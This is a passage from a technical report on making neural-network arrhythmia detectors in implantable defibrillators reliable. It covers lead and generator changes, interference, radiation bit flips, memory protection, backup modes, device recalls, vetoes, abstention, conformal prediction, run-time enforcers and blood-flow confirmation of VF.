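A new conduction block mainly causes the opposite error. The impulse normally reaches both ventricles through fast-conducting fibres. If the fibres on one side stop working, the impulse spreads through ordinary muscle instead, which widens each beat and changes its shape. Both template matching and a network can then misclassify SVT as VT. In some people the block appears only at high heart rates, so a template recorded at rest does not contain the new shape. An ICD can replace an outdated template, but a network with fixed weights has no equivalent update unless its designers build one in.

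Drugs can cause either error. Some drugs that suppress arrhythmias also slow VT, which may then stay below the rate limit and go untreated. Others slow the spread of each impulse and widen the beats, so SVT looks more like VT. A patient may start such a drug because the ICD has delivered shocks, so the signal changes soon after doctors have adjusted the settings to the old one. A heart attack can have a more lasting effect, because the new scar may support a VT that the patient has never had.

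### New leads, new generators and different electrodes

Doctors replace the generator when its battery runs down, and sometimes replace the lead as well. Either change can suddenly alter the signal. A new generator may process the signal differently even when the leads stay the same, as in the case that Lee, Salazar and Tseng described.

A network can be sensitive to details that a doctor would hardly notice. If a new arrangement reverses the electrodes, every upward wave becomes a downward one. The weighted sum of 6 in the earlier example becomes −6, and the unit outputs zero. The winners of the TinyML contest trained their network on upside-down copies of the recordings, which should make it less vulnerable to such a reversal.

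A change in sampling rate can also make a rhythm appear faster than it is. Suppose a network was trained on signals sampled 250 times per second, but a new generator takes 200 samples per second and the designers forget to convert the signal. At a heart rate of 200 beats per minute, beats are 300 ms apart, which is 75 samples at the old rate but only 60 at the new one. The network would process those 60 samples as 240 ms, equivalent to a rate of 250. Similarly, a VT or SVT at 160 would look like one at 200.

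Moving the electrodes changes what the signal contains, as well as its size, direction and timing. Electrodes under the skin pick up more from the atria and chest muscle than electrodes at the tip of a lead do. Each signal contains information that the other lacks, so no simple conversion turns one into the other. A network trained on one may have learned to rely on a feature missing from the other.

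The 2020 system for personalised detection was trained on skin recordings, while the ordinary network in the 2021 study by Jia, Wang and colleagues was trained on other people's electrograms. Before its designers adjusted it to individual patients, the 2020 system detected a similar share of dangerous events but misclassified about four times as large a share of harmless ones. The networks differed in other ways, so the difference in electrodes may explain only part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to retest a network on every electrode arrangement it will be used with.

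### Muscle noise and outside fields

Chest muscles and the diaphragm produce small, rapid electrical signals. Two electrodes close together inside the heart pick up little of this noise. The device picks up much more when it records between the lead tip and the generator's case, because the case lies next to the chest muscles. If the device counts the noise as heartbeats, it may deliver an inappropriate shock or withhold pacing from someone whose heart has no reliable rhythm of its own.

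Outside electrical sources include welding equipment, faulty appliances that leak current, and surgeons' electric knives. Mains current in the United States alternates 60 times a second, which produces a peak every 8 ms once the device has flipped the negative swings upwards. With Boston Scientific's 135 ms pause after each counted beat, a strong enough signal would produce a false beat about every 140 ms, a rate of nearly 430 beats per minute, which the device would classify as VF. Unlike VF, the waveform repeats with almost perfect regularity and far faster than any heart can beat. Filters remove much of the interference, and a network trained on examples should recognise the rest.

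Radiotherapy can also disturb the signal. The 2026 review *Systematic review of physical and dosimetric criteria for managing CIEDs in radiotherapy* explains that intense beams can produce brief currents in an implant's circuits, which the device may mistake for heartbeats.

Interference can bypass the detector. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2017) announced a software fix for subcutaneous ICDs because radio interference could cause an unintended therapy command, which even a perfect rhythm classifier would not have prevented.

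Researchers have also shown that small, deliberate changes to an electrocardiogram can make neural networks misclassify it. A network that performs well on ordinary noise may therefore still fail under attack.

### What one flipped bit can do

A neutron from cosmic radiation can strike a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It leaves the chip undamaged, but the wrong value stays until something overwrites it.

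The effect on a network depends on which bit flips. Many programs store an 8-bit weight as a whole number between −128 and 127. The first bit stands for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 3 is 00000011.

| Bit that flips | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 becomes | −125 | 67 | 35 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

If an 8-bit weight is stored in steps of 1/128, a flip in the first bit changes it from 0.02 to −0.98. A flip in the last bit would hardly matter. In the network that won the TinyML contest, a weight in the convolution layer affects 37 outputs, so one wrong bit there can distort the whole window. The error can be even larger in the usual 32-bit format, where one flip can turn 0.02 into a number with 37 digits.

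Such upsets have happened in ICDs. Bradley and Normand (1998), in *Single event upsets in implantable cardioverter defibrillators*, found that the number of upsets in patients' devices matched the number they calculated from cosmic-ray neutrons. In 2005 St. Jude Medical traced a fault in 60 of 36,000 older ICDs to cosmic radiation affecting one type of memory chip (HospiMedica's *Cosmic Rays Affect Older ICDs*, 2005). The upset drained the battery, and the defibrillator switched off (Clinica's *Doctors alerted over cosmic ray effects on St Jude's older-generation ICDs*).

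In 2017, Boston Scientific disclosed that a person with a subcutaneous ICD had died after another memory upset. The corrupted memory made the device deliver energy repeatedly, much as it does when doctors induce an arrhythmia to test it. This set off VF and disabled the device's treatment, according to CSANZ's *ANZCDACC Advisory Notice* (2017). The company's engineers reproduced the fault by corrupting two adjacent bits. They estimated the chance of a repeat at 1 in 300,000 per device over five years, MD+DI (2017) reported.

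Plettenberg (2024), in *Effects of Cosmic Radiation on Active Implanted Medical Devices*, exposed memory chips, pacemakers and ICDs to neutrons and protons to estimate how often such faults occur. The risk was low for any one person on the ground or in an aircraft, but not negligible across all the devices in use. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping in an hour. The contest winner's 2,730 parameters take up 21,840 bits at 8 bits each, so about 1 network in 520 would have a flip over ten years. Among 100,000 patients, that is about 190 flips, including about 24 in the bit that sets a weight's sign.

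Radiotherapy greatly raises the risk of malfunction. In a study of 249 courses of treatment in people with pacemakers or ICDs, 18 caused malfunctions. Fifteen of these were memory upsets, all with beams that produce neutrons (HospiMedica's *Implantable Devices May Fail During Cancer Radiotherapy* (2015)). *Incidence and Predictors of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices Malfunction with Radiotherapy Treatment* reports the highest risk with photon beams of at least 10 megavolts or a dose to the device above 5 gray. According to *Risk of cardiac implantable device malfunction in cancer patients receiving proton therapy*, newer chips may be more vulnerable because tightly packed circuits are more sensitive to radiation. A learned detector that needs a dense modern processor may therefore be at greater risk.

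Engineers can measure a network's vulnerability by fault injection, which means deliberately changing bits and watching the output, as Boston Scientific's engineers did with their device. A small network can be tested thoroughly. At 1 millisecond per window, a program would need about six hours to flip each of the 21,840 bits in turn and run 1,000 test windows after each flip. The windows would have to include every important rhythm, since a damaged weight might spoil VF detection without affecting normal beats.

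### Protecting the memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each number. One common scheme stores an 8-bit weight and four check bits in 12 positions, with the check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each check bit has a group of positions, numbered by the check bit's position, and is set so that the group contains an even number of ones. Every position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to its own, so position 3 belongs to groups 1 and 2, and position 5 to groups 1 and 4.

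Suppose the weight's first bit is stored in position 3 and flips, so the weight changes from 3 to −125. Groups 1 and 2 now each contain an odd number of ones. The group numbers add up to 3, so the memory flips the bit in position 3 back, which restores the weight to 3.

Two flips defeat this scheme, and the death disclosed in 2017 shows why such double errors matter. If positions 3 and 5 both change, group 1 looks correct because two of its bits have flipped. Groups 2 and 4 are odd, which points to position 6, so the memory flips that bit even though it was correct. A thirteenth bit that checks the whole word lets the device detect a double error, but not correct it. Designers can also place the bits of one word far apart on the chip, so that a single particle is unlikely to flip two of them.

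A checksum protects a whole block of memory, such as the one holding a network's weights. The device calculates a number from all the weights, compares it with one stored earlier, and reloads the weights from a spare copy if the two differ. This works well for weights because they normally stay the same after training, but poorly for working memory, where values are supposed to change. The two bits in the fatal case were in working memory, so the device's own checks did not detect them. A network's intermediate results would be just as hard to check, but the device replaces them with every new window, so an error there should not last. If the device adapts its network to the patient, it must calculate a new checksum after each legitimate change.

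Software must reset a watchdog timer at regular intervals. If the software gets stuck and misses a reset, the timer restarts the processor. The timer would not detect a corrupted weight, because a network with wrong weights still finishes its calculation on time.

### The backup mode

If the main processor in a Boston Scientific ICD resets three times within about 48 hours, separate, very simple circuits take over permanently, and the patient needs a new device. The company calls this Safety Mode, and Boston Scientific (2026) lists its settings.

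| Setting | Standard, with one zone | Safety Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 200 beats per minute | 165 beats per minute |
| Time above the limit | 2.5 seconds | 1 second |
| Minimum sensing threshold | 0.6 mV | 0.25 mV |
| Maximum shocks per episode | 8 | 5, all committed |

The backup is designed to treat when the rhythm is uncertain. Its lower threshold makes it less likely to miss small VF waves, but it records between the lead tip and the generator's case, so it picks up more muscle noise. The listed settings include no discriminators, so the invented patient whose atrial fibrillation drove the ventricles at about 175 beats per minute could receive up to five full-strength shocks while awake. Nobody can reprogram these settings, except to switch off the treatment of fast rhythms. The ICD beeps 16 times every six hours until a clinician connects it to a programmer.

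For someone whose processor has failed, the emergency circuits are much better than no protection, but they would be a poor response to a fault confined to a learned detector. If only the network's checksum fails, the device could switch the network off and continue with its ordinary rules, including their usual zones and discriminators. It would then use the emergency circuits only if the processor itself failed.

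A large pacemaker recall shows that a backup mode can cause harm. In some of Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers, the battery's internal resistance rises with age. Radio communication draws extra power, which can lower the voltage enough to reset the processor. Three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker into its backup mode, called Safety Mode, even though the processor works properly.

The pacemakers' backup, Safety Mode, also records between the lead tip and the case with the same low threshold, so muscle noise can stop the pacing. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reported two deaths among people who depended on their pacemakers. It also cited a study in which 52% of the patients at risk of harm from Safety Mode had major complications after their device entered it. The fault was rare overall (1,360 cases among 1.8 million pacemakers distributed), but the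 lifetime rate reached 3.3% in the worst-affected group.

Boston Scientific's remedy was software that switches off radio communication before the battery gets too weak. FDA's record of the resulting action, *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), is dated 10 October 2025. The first version of the software did not switch off every kind of radio activity, and a magnet could make it disable communication by mistake. The company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries by 18 March 2026, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*.

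### Which parts fail in serious recalls

The October 2025 recall concerns pacemakers, but it appears in FDA's list of ICD recalls. This is probably because FDA files some of these pacemakers under the product code for ICDs, as it did in *Class 2 Device Recall VISIONIST X4 CRTP* (2018). The list contains 19 recalls since 2021, seven of them in Class I, the most serious category. Readers can learn little about detection from these counts, because the faulty part varies so much between recalls. Five of Boston Scientific's notices, including one from before 2021, illustrate this variation.

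| Notice | Device | Part at fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Subcutaneous ICD | Memory | VF, with no detection or treatment |
| 2022 | Subcutaneous ICD | Battery | Battery drains too early |
| 2023 | Subcutaneous ICD | Interaction with the home communicator | No detection for 24 hours |
| August 2025 | Defibrillation lead | Shock coil | Shock too weak |
| October 2025 | Pacemaker | Battery | Unnecessary switch to Safety Mode |

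The August 2025 recall concerned leads whose shock coils have a coating called ePTFE. Calcium can build up around the coil over many years and insulate it, raising its resistance. At the same voltage, an increase from 50 to 150 ohms cuts the current to a third, so less energy reaches the heart. FDA's *Update on Alert* warns that above 150 ohms, as many as 1 in 10 life-saving shocks may fail. Boston Scientific had reported 16 deaths and 386 serious injuries by 24 July 2025.

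The shock failed in these patients, so a better detector would not have saved them. Sachdev (2025) notes in *Boston Scientific Advisory regarding the potential for shock coil calcification* that the leads' sensing and pacing are not known to be affected. That is reassuring for current detectors, which count beats at the lead tip. A learned detector that also used the coil's signal would need separate testing on calcified leads.

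Boston Scientific advises doctors to track the resistance, because it rises gradually and gives years of warning. Other faults in the shock system may show up only when a shock is needed. A worn battery or a leaking capacitor can lengthen the charging time. In subcutaneous ICDs, the company has also warned of electrical overstress during the shock. Battery faults are easier to catch if the device measures its battery voltage. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2022) describes an improved alert for subcutaneous ICDs whose batteries drained too fast because of hydrogen. The affected group included about 28,000 active devices.

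The 2023 notice is the clearest example of a detection fault. RecallCheck's *EMBLEM S-ICD Pulse Generator Model A209* (2023) describes a rare interaction with the communicator in the patient's home that could stop a subcutaneous ICD from sensing the heart for 24 hours. FDA put the recall in Class II, a less serious category than that of the two 2025 recalls. If 5 in 100 patients have a dangerous arrhythmia each year, the chance of one on any given day is about 1 in 7,300, so such a gap would leave most patients unharmed. But no algorithm, learned or hand-written, could detect VF during those hours, because it would have no signal to classify.

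## Checks inside the device that catch or limit errors

Damaged leads, new scars and unusual VF will sometimes cause a learned detector to make errors, so the device needs ways to catch them or limit the harm they do. Most checks reduce one kind of error at the risk of increasing the other. For example, a check that can stop an inappropriate shock can usually also stop one the patient needs.

### Joining a learned detector to the existing rules

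A learned detector can replace the existing rules and alone determine whether the device treats. The Jewel's random forest works roughly this way, although the patient can still cancel a shock. Alternatively, a manufacturer can keep the rules and let a network block a shock or add a detection the rules missed. ICDs already combine rules in both ways. Discriminators can block treatment when the heart rate is high, and Abbott's VF Therapy Assurance can add a shock.

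With a veto, the device treats only if both detectors agree. If the network can add detections, either detector is enough. Suppose the detectors miss shares *a* and *b* of dangerous episodes, and both miss a share *c*. Then

missed if both must agree = a + b − c,

missed if either suffices = c.

The overlap *c* can range from zero to the smaller of *a* and *b*. If each detector misses 1%, requiring both to agree gives a miss rate between 1% and 2%, and accepting either gives one between 0% and 1%. The formulas swap for false detections, because the agreement rule produces a false detection only when both detectors are wrong. The table assumes that each detector also wrongly detects 5% of harmless episodes.

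| Rule and error | Lowest possible | If errors are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both must agree: missed | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |
| Both must agree: false detections | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Either suffices: missed | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Either suffices: false detections | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |

If the two detectors miss different dangerous episodes but misclassify the same harmless ones, a veto can double the number of missed arrhythmias without preventing any false detections. This could happen if a new conduction block causes both the template and the network to misclassify SVT as VT, while each detector misses different forms of VF.

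Even with independent errors, a network with these error rates and an unlimited veto would prevent many inappropriate treatments, but some patients would die because it blocked treatment they needed. At the rates in the head-to-head study, about 5,000 of every 100,000 people with ICDs have a dangerous episode each year, and about 1,500 receive inappropriate treatment. The network would spare about 1,400 people inappropriate treatment, but it would also block treatment in about 50 dangerous episodes that the existing rules had detected.

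Adding a source of information can also add errors. In *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection*, one patient's device missed atrial beats and then treated a normal fast rhythm. Doctors switched the device to an algorithm that used only the ventricular signal.

### A veto with a time limit

A designer can limit the harm from a wrong veto by letting it expire. Suppose the existing rules would start treatment at time *R*, the network agrees at time *N*, and the veto may last at most *D* seconds. Treatment then starts at

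T = min(max(R, N), R + D).

*T* can never be later than *R* + *D*, even if the network's output never agrees with the existing rules. The timer alone guarantees this limit, so nobody has to show that the network is accurate. In the earlier VF example, the existing rules would start preparing a shock about 3.7 seconds after the VF began, so with an eight-second limit the device would start by about 11.7 seconds. The timer must run separately from the network so that it still expires if the network's program gets stuck.

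The device could also charge its capacitors while the network is analysing the signal. An eight-second veto would then usually end before charging does, so it need not delay the shock. Charging early would use more battery energy, because the device would sometimes charge for a shock that it then cancels.

A longer limit on the veto may be acceptable for slower rhythms, since patients in MADIT-RIT's long-delay group waited up to a minute for treatment without fainting more often. The trial provides no support for a long veto during the fastest rhythms, because the devices waited only 2.5 seconds before treating them.

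The time limit on the veto does not cap the number of inappropriate shocks, because the device treats any SVT that is still going when the veto expires, as it does when existing discriminators time out. If SVTs lasted ten minutes on average and were equally likely to stop at any moment, only 1.7% would stop within ten seconds and 9.5% within a minute. A short veto would therefore mostly help with brief SVTs and bursts of noise.

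The limit also doesn't help if the rate rule never detects the VF, because *R* then never occurs. Even after detection, undersensing can make the limit ineffective. If a few missed waves reset the counter and each new detection gives the network another eight seconds, the delays can add up indefinitely. The timer should therefore keep running until the device has good evidence that a normal rhythm has returned.

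Some ICDs limit their vetoes by heart rate instead. *Early Experience with the Subcutaneous ICD* describes a device whose discriminators can withhold treatment only below the VF limit. Above that limit, the device decides from the rate alone. This protects patients with very fast VF from a wrong veto, but the discriminators no longer protect against errors that make the measured rate too high.

*T-Wave Oversensing with Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* shows this problem in electrograms from patients. In one episode, a device detected that it was counting T waves and correctly withheld treatment. In another, the same kind of error led to treatment because two vetoes were inactive. Intervals of 140 ms or shorter had disabled the T-wave check, and the measured rhythm was too fast for the beat-shape check to apply. In a third episode, the T-wave check needed six sensed beats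 in a row, but occasional pacing interrupted the sequence. These cases do not show how often the checks fail, but designers of a learned veto should test the conditions that switch it off as carefully as they test the network.

### When the network abstains

A network can also leave difficult cases to the existing rules. Two numbers describe such a network, the share of cases it decides and its error rate among them. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines them as

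share decided: φ = E[g(X)],

error rate among decided cases: R = E[l(h(X), Y) × g(X)] / φ.

Here *g*(*X*) is 1 if the network decides and 0 if it abstains, and *l* is 1 if its output *h*(*X*) differs from the true label *Y* and 0 if it matches. A stricter confidence threshold usually lowers both numbers.

In an ICD, the error rate among decided cases is only part of the total:

total error rate = φ × R + (1 − φ) × F,

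where *F* is the error rate of the existing rules on the cases that the network left to them. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 episodes. It then abstains on 100 of them, including 30 that it would have got wrong. Its error rate falls from 4% to 1.1%, or 10 of 900. If the existing rules misclassify 10 of the other 100, the total falls to 20 errors. If they misclassify 40, it rises to 50, and the patient would have been better off if the network had never abstained. The calculation should also count missed arrhythmias and false detections separately, since abstaining may reduce one and increase the other.

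Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, tested abstention in software for external defibrillators. The software has to recognise shockable rhythms during chest compressions, which add a large artifact to the ECG. The researchers trained three identical networks on different mixtures of rhythms. The network trained on a balanced mixture classifies each eight-second segment first. If its output is "shockable", a network trained mostly on shockable rhythms classifies the segment again, and if its output is "non-shockable", a network trained mostly on non-shockable rhythms does. The software abstains if the two classifications differ.

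The test used recordings from 464 people who were not in the training data, mixed with artifacts from real chest compressions. When the artifact had the same power as the ECG, the software abstained on 1.07–1.48% of segments. It met the AHA's goals for the two groups of rhythms with enough recordings to judge, with specificity of at least 99.2% for normal rhythm and 95.5% for the other non-shockable rhythms apart from asystole.

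Lim and colleagues also compared their method with four other abstention rules, set to abstain equally often. Without added noise, the error rate on segments where the rule did not abstain was 2.8% for their method and 2.9–3.3% for the others. Disagreement between the networks was therefore a slightly better warning of error than low confidence in a single network.

Abstaining had limited benefit, though. The software set aside about 1.2 segments in 100 and still misclassified 2.8 in 100, so it caught at most 30% of the balanced network's errors. When the artifact had twice the power of the ECG, the error rate rose above 4% and the software failed both AHA goals. At the lower artifact level, the software met the goals in all six tests, while a single network of about the same total size that never abstained met them in five. The differences between the two designs were not statistically significant.

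The results also depend on how researchers score segments that the algorithm leaves undecided. Lim and colleagues counted them all as non-shockable, which gave a sensitivity for VF of 98.2%. Excluding them would have raised it to 99.1%. They note that the commercial system cprINSIGHT reached no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and that its published accuracy covers only the rest.

When an external defibrillator cannot classify a segment, it can prompt the rescuer to pause chest compressions, which gives a cleaner signal. An ICD can only wait for another window or fall back on its existing rules. The network for atrial alerts made few errors when its confidence was high, but it left uncertain recordings for clinicians to review, which an ICD cannot do during VF.

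### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A network's confidence need not match how often it is right. Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled recordings, called the calibration set, to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its output is a set of possible labels, *C*(*X*). *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes the guarantee, which has the form

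P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.1, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This percentage is the coverage.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 recordings. For each one, the designer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, *q*. For a new recording, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than *q*. If the new recording comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the prediction set includes the correct label.

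If *q* is 0.6, a label needs a probability of at least 0.4 to be included in the set. If the network gives 0.95 to "dangerous" and 0.05 to "harmless", the set contains only "dangerous", and the device can act on it. If the network gives 0.55 and 0.45, the set contains both labels, so the network abstains. If *q* were 0.3, a label would need at least 0.7, so those last two probabilities would produce an empty set, and the network should also abstain.

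The guarantee is an average over all windows. If 1% of windows show VF, a method could cover 91% of the harmless windows and none of the VF and still reach 90% overall. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) also found that coverage fell below its target when the mix of labels changed. A calibration set that is half VF would therefore be a poor guide to coverage in daily life, where VF is much rarer.

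Designers can calibrate each rhythm separately, so that the guarantee applies to VF specifically. But 99.9% coverage of VF then requires at least 999 VF recordings, ideally from different patients. With fewer, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list of scores, so the prediction set has to include "dangerous" every time.

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration recordings and the new one could swap places without changing their joint probability distribution. Distribution shift, where the signals in use differ statistically from those in the calibration set, breaks this assumption. A new lead or scar can cause such a shift, and the device cannot detect the loss of coverage without knowing the true rhythms.

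Coverage can fall far below its target when this happens. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models for chronic kidney disease reached only 22–25% coverage in a second group of patients, against a target of 90%. One model still gave a single answer for every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found coverage between 12% and 100% across prediction tasks from the COVID-19 pandemic. Two standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so their results did not distinguish harmless shifts from disastrous ones.

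Differences between patients can have a similar effect. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tailored calibration to each patient when detecting seizures in brain recordings, which improved coverage by more than 20 percentage points. In an ICD, this would require examples of the patient's own VF, which is also the obstacle to adjusting a network to one patient.

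A study of wrist sensors comes closer to rhythm detection. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) simulated 260,000 signals from optical pulse sensors and added artifacts to most of them. They tested a convolutional network that received the raw signal and a second detector that used measures of pulse irregularity and a signal-quality score. The table shows the results when the sensor shifted on the skin for 12 seconds of a 25-second signal. The last two columns use conformal prediction with 90% coverage.

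| Detector | Sensitivity, clean signal | Sensitivity, sensor shifted | Flagged as uncertain, clean | Flagged as uncertain, shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network on raw signal | 92% | 40% | 3% | 6% |
| Irregularity measures and quality score | 94% | 63% | 7% | 34% |

The network missed most of the atrial fibrillation, but conformal prediction flagged hardly any more of its outputs than before. The quality score may explain why the other detector gave more warning. Discarding uncertain outputs also removed 36–64% of that detector's false positives, compared with 6–12% of the network's.

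None of these studies used electrograms. In an ICD, conformal prediction could reduce false detections and missed arrhythmias when signals resemble those in the calibration set. Damaged leads and changes in the heart produce different signals, and the guarantee does not hold for them.

### Checking whether the signal is usable and familiar

A separate filter can check the signal before the network classifies it. A signal-quality check looks for known problems, such as noise from a broken lead. An unfamiliar-input check measures how far the signal is from the training data, so it can also flag problems nobody anticipated.

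Current ICDs have quality checks, such as algorithms that recognise lead noise. The Medtronic devices in *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator* also lengthen the detection time for VF if they find signs of a damaged lead. This gives brief noise time to stop, but it delays treatment if the patient has real VF.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, tested unfamiliar-input filters on skin ECGs. Their most efficient filter, Deep SVDD, is a small network trained to map every acceptable recording close to a fixed point *c*. If *f*(*x*) is where it places a new recording, the anomaly score is the squared distance

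s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖².

The system rejects recordings whose score is above a threshold and classifies the rest. If the filter uses energy *E*_f, the classifier uses *E*_c and the filter rejects a share *r*, the average energy per recording is

E_f + (1 − r) × E_c.

Other methods measure uncertainty by running the classifier many times with some of its units randomly switched off, or by running several separately trained classifiers. These methods use about *K* × *E*_c of energy for *K* runs, and rejecting a recording saves none of it because the runs are already complete.

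Ibrahim and colleagues left one group of heart diseases out of the training data at a time, then tested the system on recordings that included both the missing diseases and added noise. The filter raised the share of recordings handled correctly by 15.0–19.4 percentage points compared with a classifier that never rejected anything. Filtering and classifying each recording used an estimated 1.93–6.99 millijoules, compared with 52.53 for the method that switches units off.

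The gain in accuracy is probably overstated. The measure credits correct rejections, which a classifier that never rejects cannot make, so almost any reasonable filter would score higher. The researchers also reported each method's results at the threshold that worked best on the test data, which a manufacturer could not know in advance. The energy use looks manageable for an implant. Running the system every ten seconds for 15 minutes a day would use about 63–230 joules a year, about as much as two to six 36-joule shocks.

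An unfamiliar signal may be dangerous. VF after a long untreated VT may have waves smaller than any in the training data, and a good filter should flag it as unfamiliar. If the device then withheld treatment, the filter would cause the error it should prevent. The device should therefore apply its existing rules to any signal the filter rejects.

The effect on the patient depends on how the designer combined the network with those rules. If the network can only veto shocks, rejecting its input removes the veto, which protects a patient with unusual VF but allows more inappropriate shocks from unusual noise. If the network can only add detections, rejecting its input prevents false detections from noise but may miss unusual VF that only the network would have detected. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test VF or electrograms, so the size of either effect in an ICD is unknown.

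Designers can also give the classifier information that lets it detect a poor signal. Lim and colleagues scaled every ECG to the same height but supplied its original height as a separate input. Specificity for asystole rose from 63.5% to 89.3%, and sensitivity for VF hardly changed. This supports the earlier suggestion that a network should receive both the scaled ECG and its original height, although the test included only nine people with asystole.

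### Run-time enforcement

Run-time enforcement checks the device's commands, whereas the checks described so far assess whether a classification is right. A small program, called an enforcer, sits between the main software and the heart. It compares each command with a list of safety rules and changes any command that would break one. Because the enforcer is small, engineers can prove properties of it that they could not prove of a neural network.

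*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) presents a version for devices that must respond immediately. At every step, the enforcer reads the signals from the heart, corrects them if necessary and passes them to the main program. It then checks the program's output before releasing it. The researchers proved that their method always obeys the rules, never changes a command unnecessarily and never delays a response to a later step.

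One pacemaker rule sets a minimum time between a ventricular beat and the next pacing pulse. Suppose the minimum is three steps and the heart beats at step 1. If faulty software tries to pace at steps 2, 4, 5 and 8, the enforcer blocks the pulses at steps 2 and 5 and releases those at 4 and 8. Another rule requires a beat or a pulse within a maximum time, so the enforcer adds a pulse if the software fails to pace.

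Some rules cannot be enforced. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that an enforcer exists only if every permitted state has at least one next step that also obeys the rules. Suppose an ICD must deliver a shock within 20 seconds of detection, and charging takes nine seconds. If the network's veto has prevented charging for 15 seconds, no command can meet the deadline. The enforcer therefore has to start charging by the 11th second. With a rule like this, an enforcer could guarantee that the veto stays time-limited even if the network's software failed.

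In tests of a simulated pacemaker, the enforcer increased the average computing time per step by 14%, from 7.3 to 8.3 microseconds. Roop (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, describes enforcers built as circuits so that software updates or attacks can't change them. One circuit enforced five pacemaker timing rules with a delay of about 0.2 microseconds. Its estimated power use was 0.07 mW, or 23 µA at 3 volts, which is more than the TinyML winner's network would use for its calculations if it ran continuously. This estimate is for a general programmable chip, and a dedicated circuit should need less power.

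Engineers used a model checker, a program that examines every possible state, to confirm that the circuit could never enter a forbidden one. This check matters because the enforcer can override everything else, so, as Roop points out, the failure rate of the whole system becomes that of the enforcer. The enforcer also needs correct inputs. If a damaged lead produces false beats, the enforcer may follow all its rules and still do the wrong thing.

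*Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control* (2010) describes an earlier design, a wrapper that keeps commands to a pacemaker within verified limits. Its designers ran it with a pacemaker simulator. Newer enforcers can handle quantities that change continuously. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) tested one on a simulated car's cruise control. It predicted that the car would get too close to the one ahead and inserted a command to slow down. An ICD might use the same approach for the voltage on its capacitors, which rises gradually during charging.

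In an ICD, an enforcer could block a shock when no part of the device has detected an arrhythmia. Such a rule might have prevented the death in which corrupted memory made a subcutaneous ICD deliver energy repeatedly, provided the enforcer had its own undamaged memory. But no enforcer can guarantee that the device shocks only VF, because that depends on the diagnosis. A badly chosen rule can also cause harm, such as a strict limit on the number of shocks, which would protect a patient with a noisy lead but could kill one whose VF keeps returning. The pacemaker tests used simulated signals, so they provide no evidence about errors on electrograms.

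### Confirming VF by blood flow

The network and the existing rules both depend on the electrogram, so a bad signal can make both wrong at the same time. Blood flow provides more independent evidence, because a strong pulse rules out VF whatever the electrogram looks like.

In *Quantification of Electromechanical Coupling to Prevent Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks*, Keene, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2019) tested this in 50 people whose doctors induced VF while implanting an ICD. A laser sensor on the skin measured blood flow from the light reflected by moving red blood cells. The researchers compared three measures calculated over six-second windows of the signal: the average flow, the height of its swings, and how well its pulses matched the electrical beats.

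The third method checks whether a pulse follows each beat. Movement can make the flow signal swing as much as a heartbeat does, but the timing of those swings rarely matches the electrogram. If the method finds no matching pulse, it repeats the check using beats from another electrode, in case the main lead has broken. It also repeats the check with some of the counted beats left out, in case the device has counted T waves as beats.

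| Test | Average flow | Height of swings | Match with beats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VF told apart from the same patient's earlier rhythm | 76% | 48% | 100% |
| Simulated broken lead recognised as not VF | 52% | 62% | 100% |
| Simulated double-counting recognised as not VF | 52% | 62% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the 50 patients. The matching method also worked in 12 healthy volunteers who ran on a treadmill until their heart rates averaged 184 beats per minute. The method used the same threshold for everyone, so the device would not need a recent measurement for comparison and could leave the sensor off until it detected possible VF.

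These are the best results for any check in this section that researchers have tested during VF in patients. The tests used ICD electrograms where available and skin ECGs otherwise. The method made no errors in 50 patients, but the true share of patients whose VF it would mistake for a rhythm with a pulse could still be almost 6%. The patients were sedated or anaesthetised and lying still, with the sensor outside the body. The broken-lead test was also easier than real life when no atrial signal was available, because the researchers then used a time-shifted copy of the patient's clean ventricular signal as the second source. A device with one broken lead would not have that clean copy.

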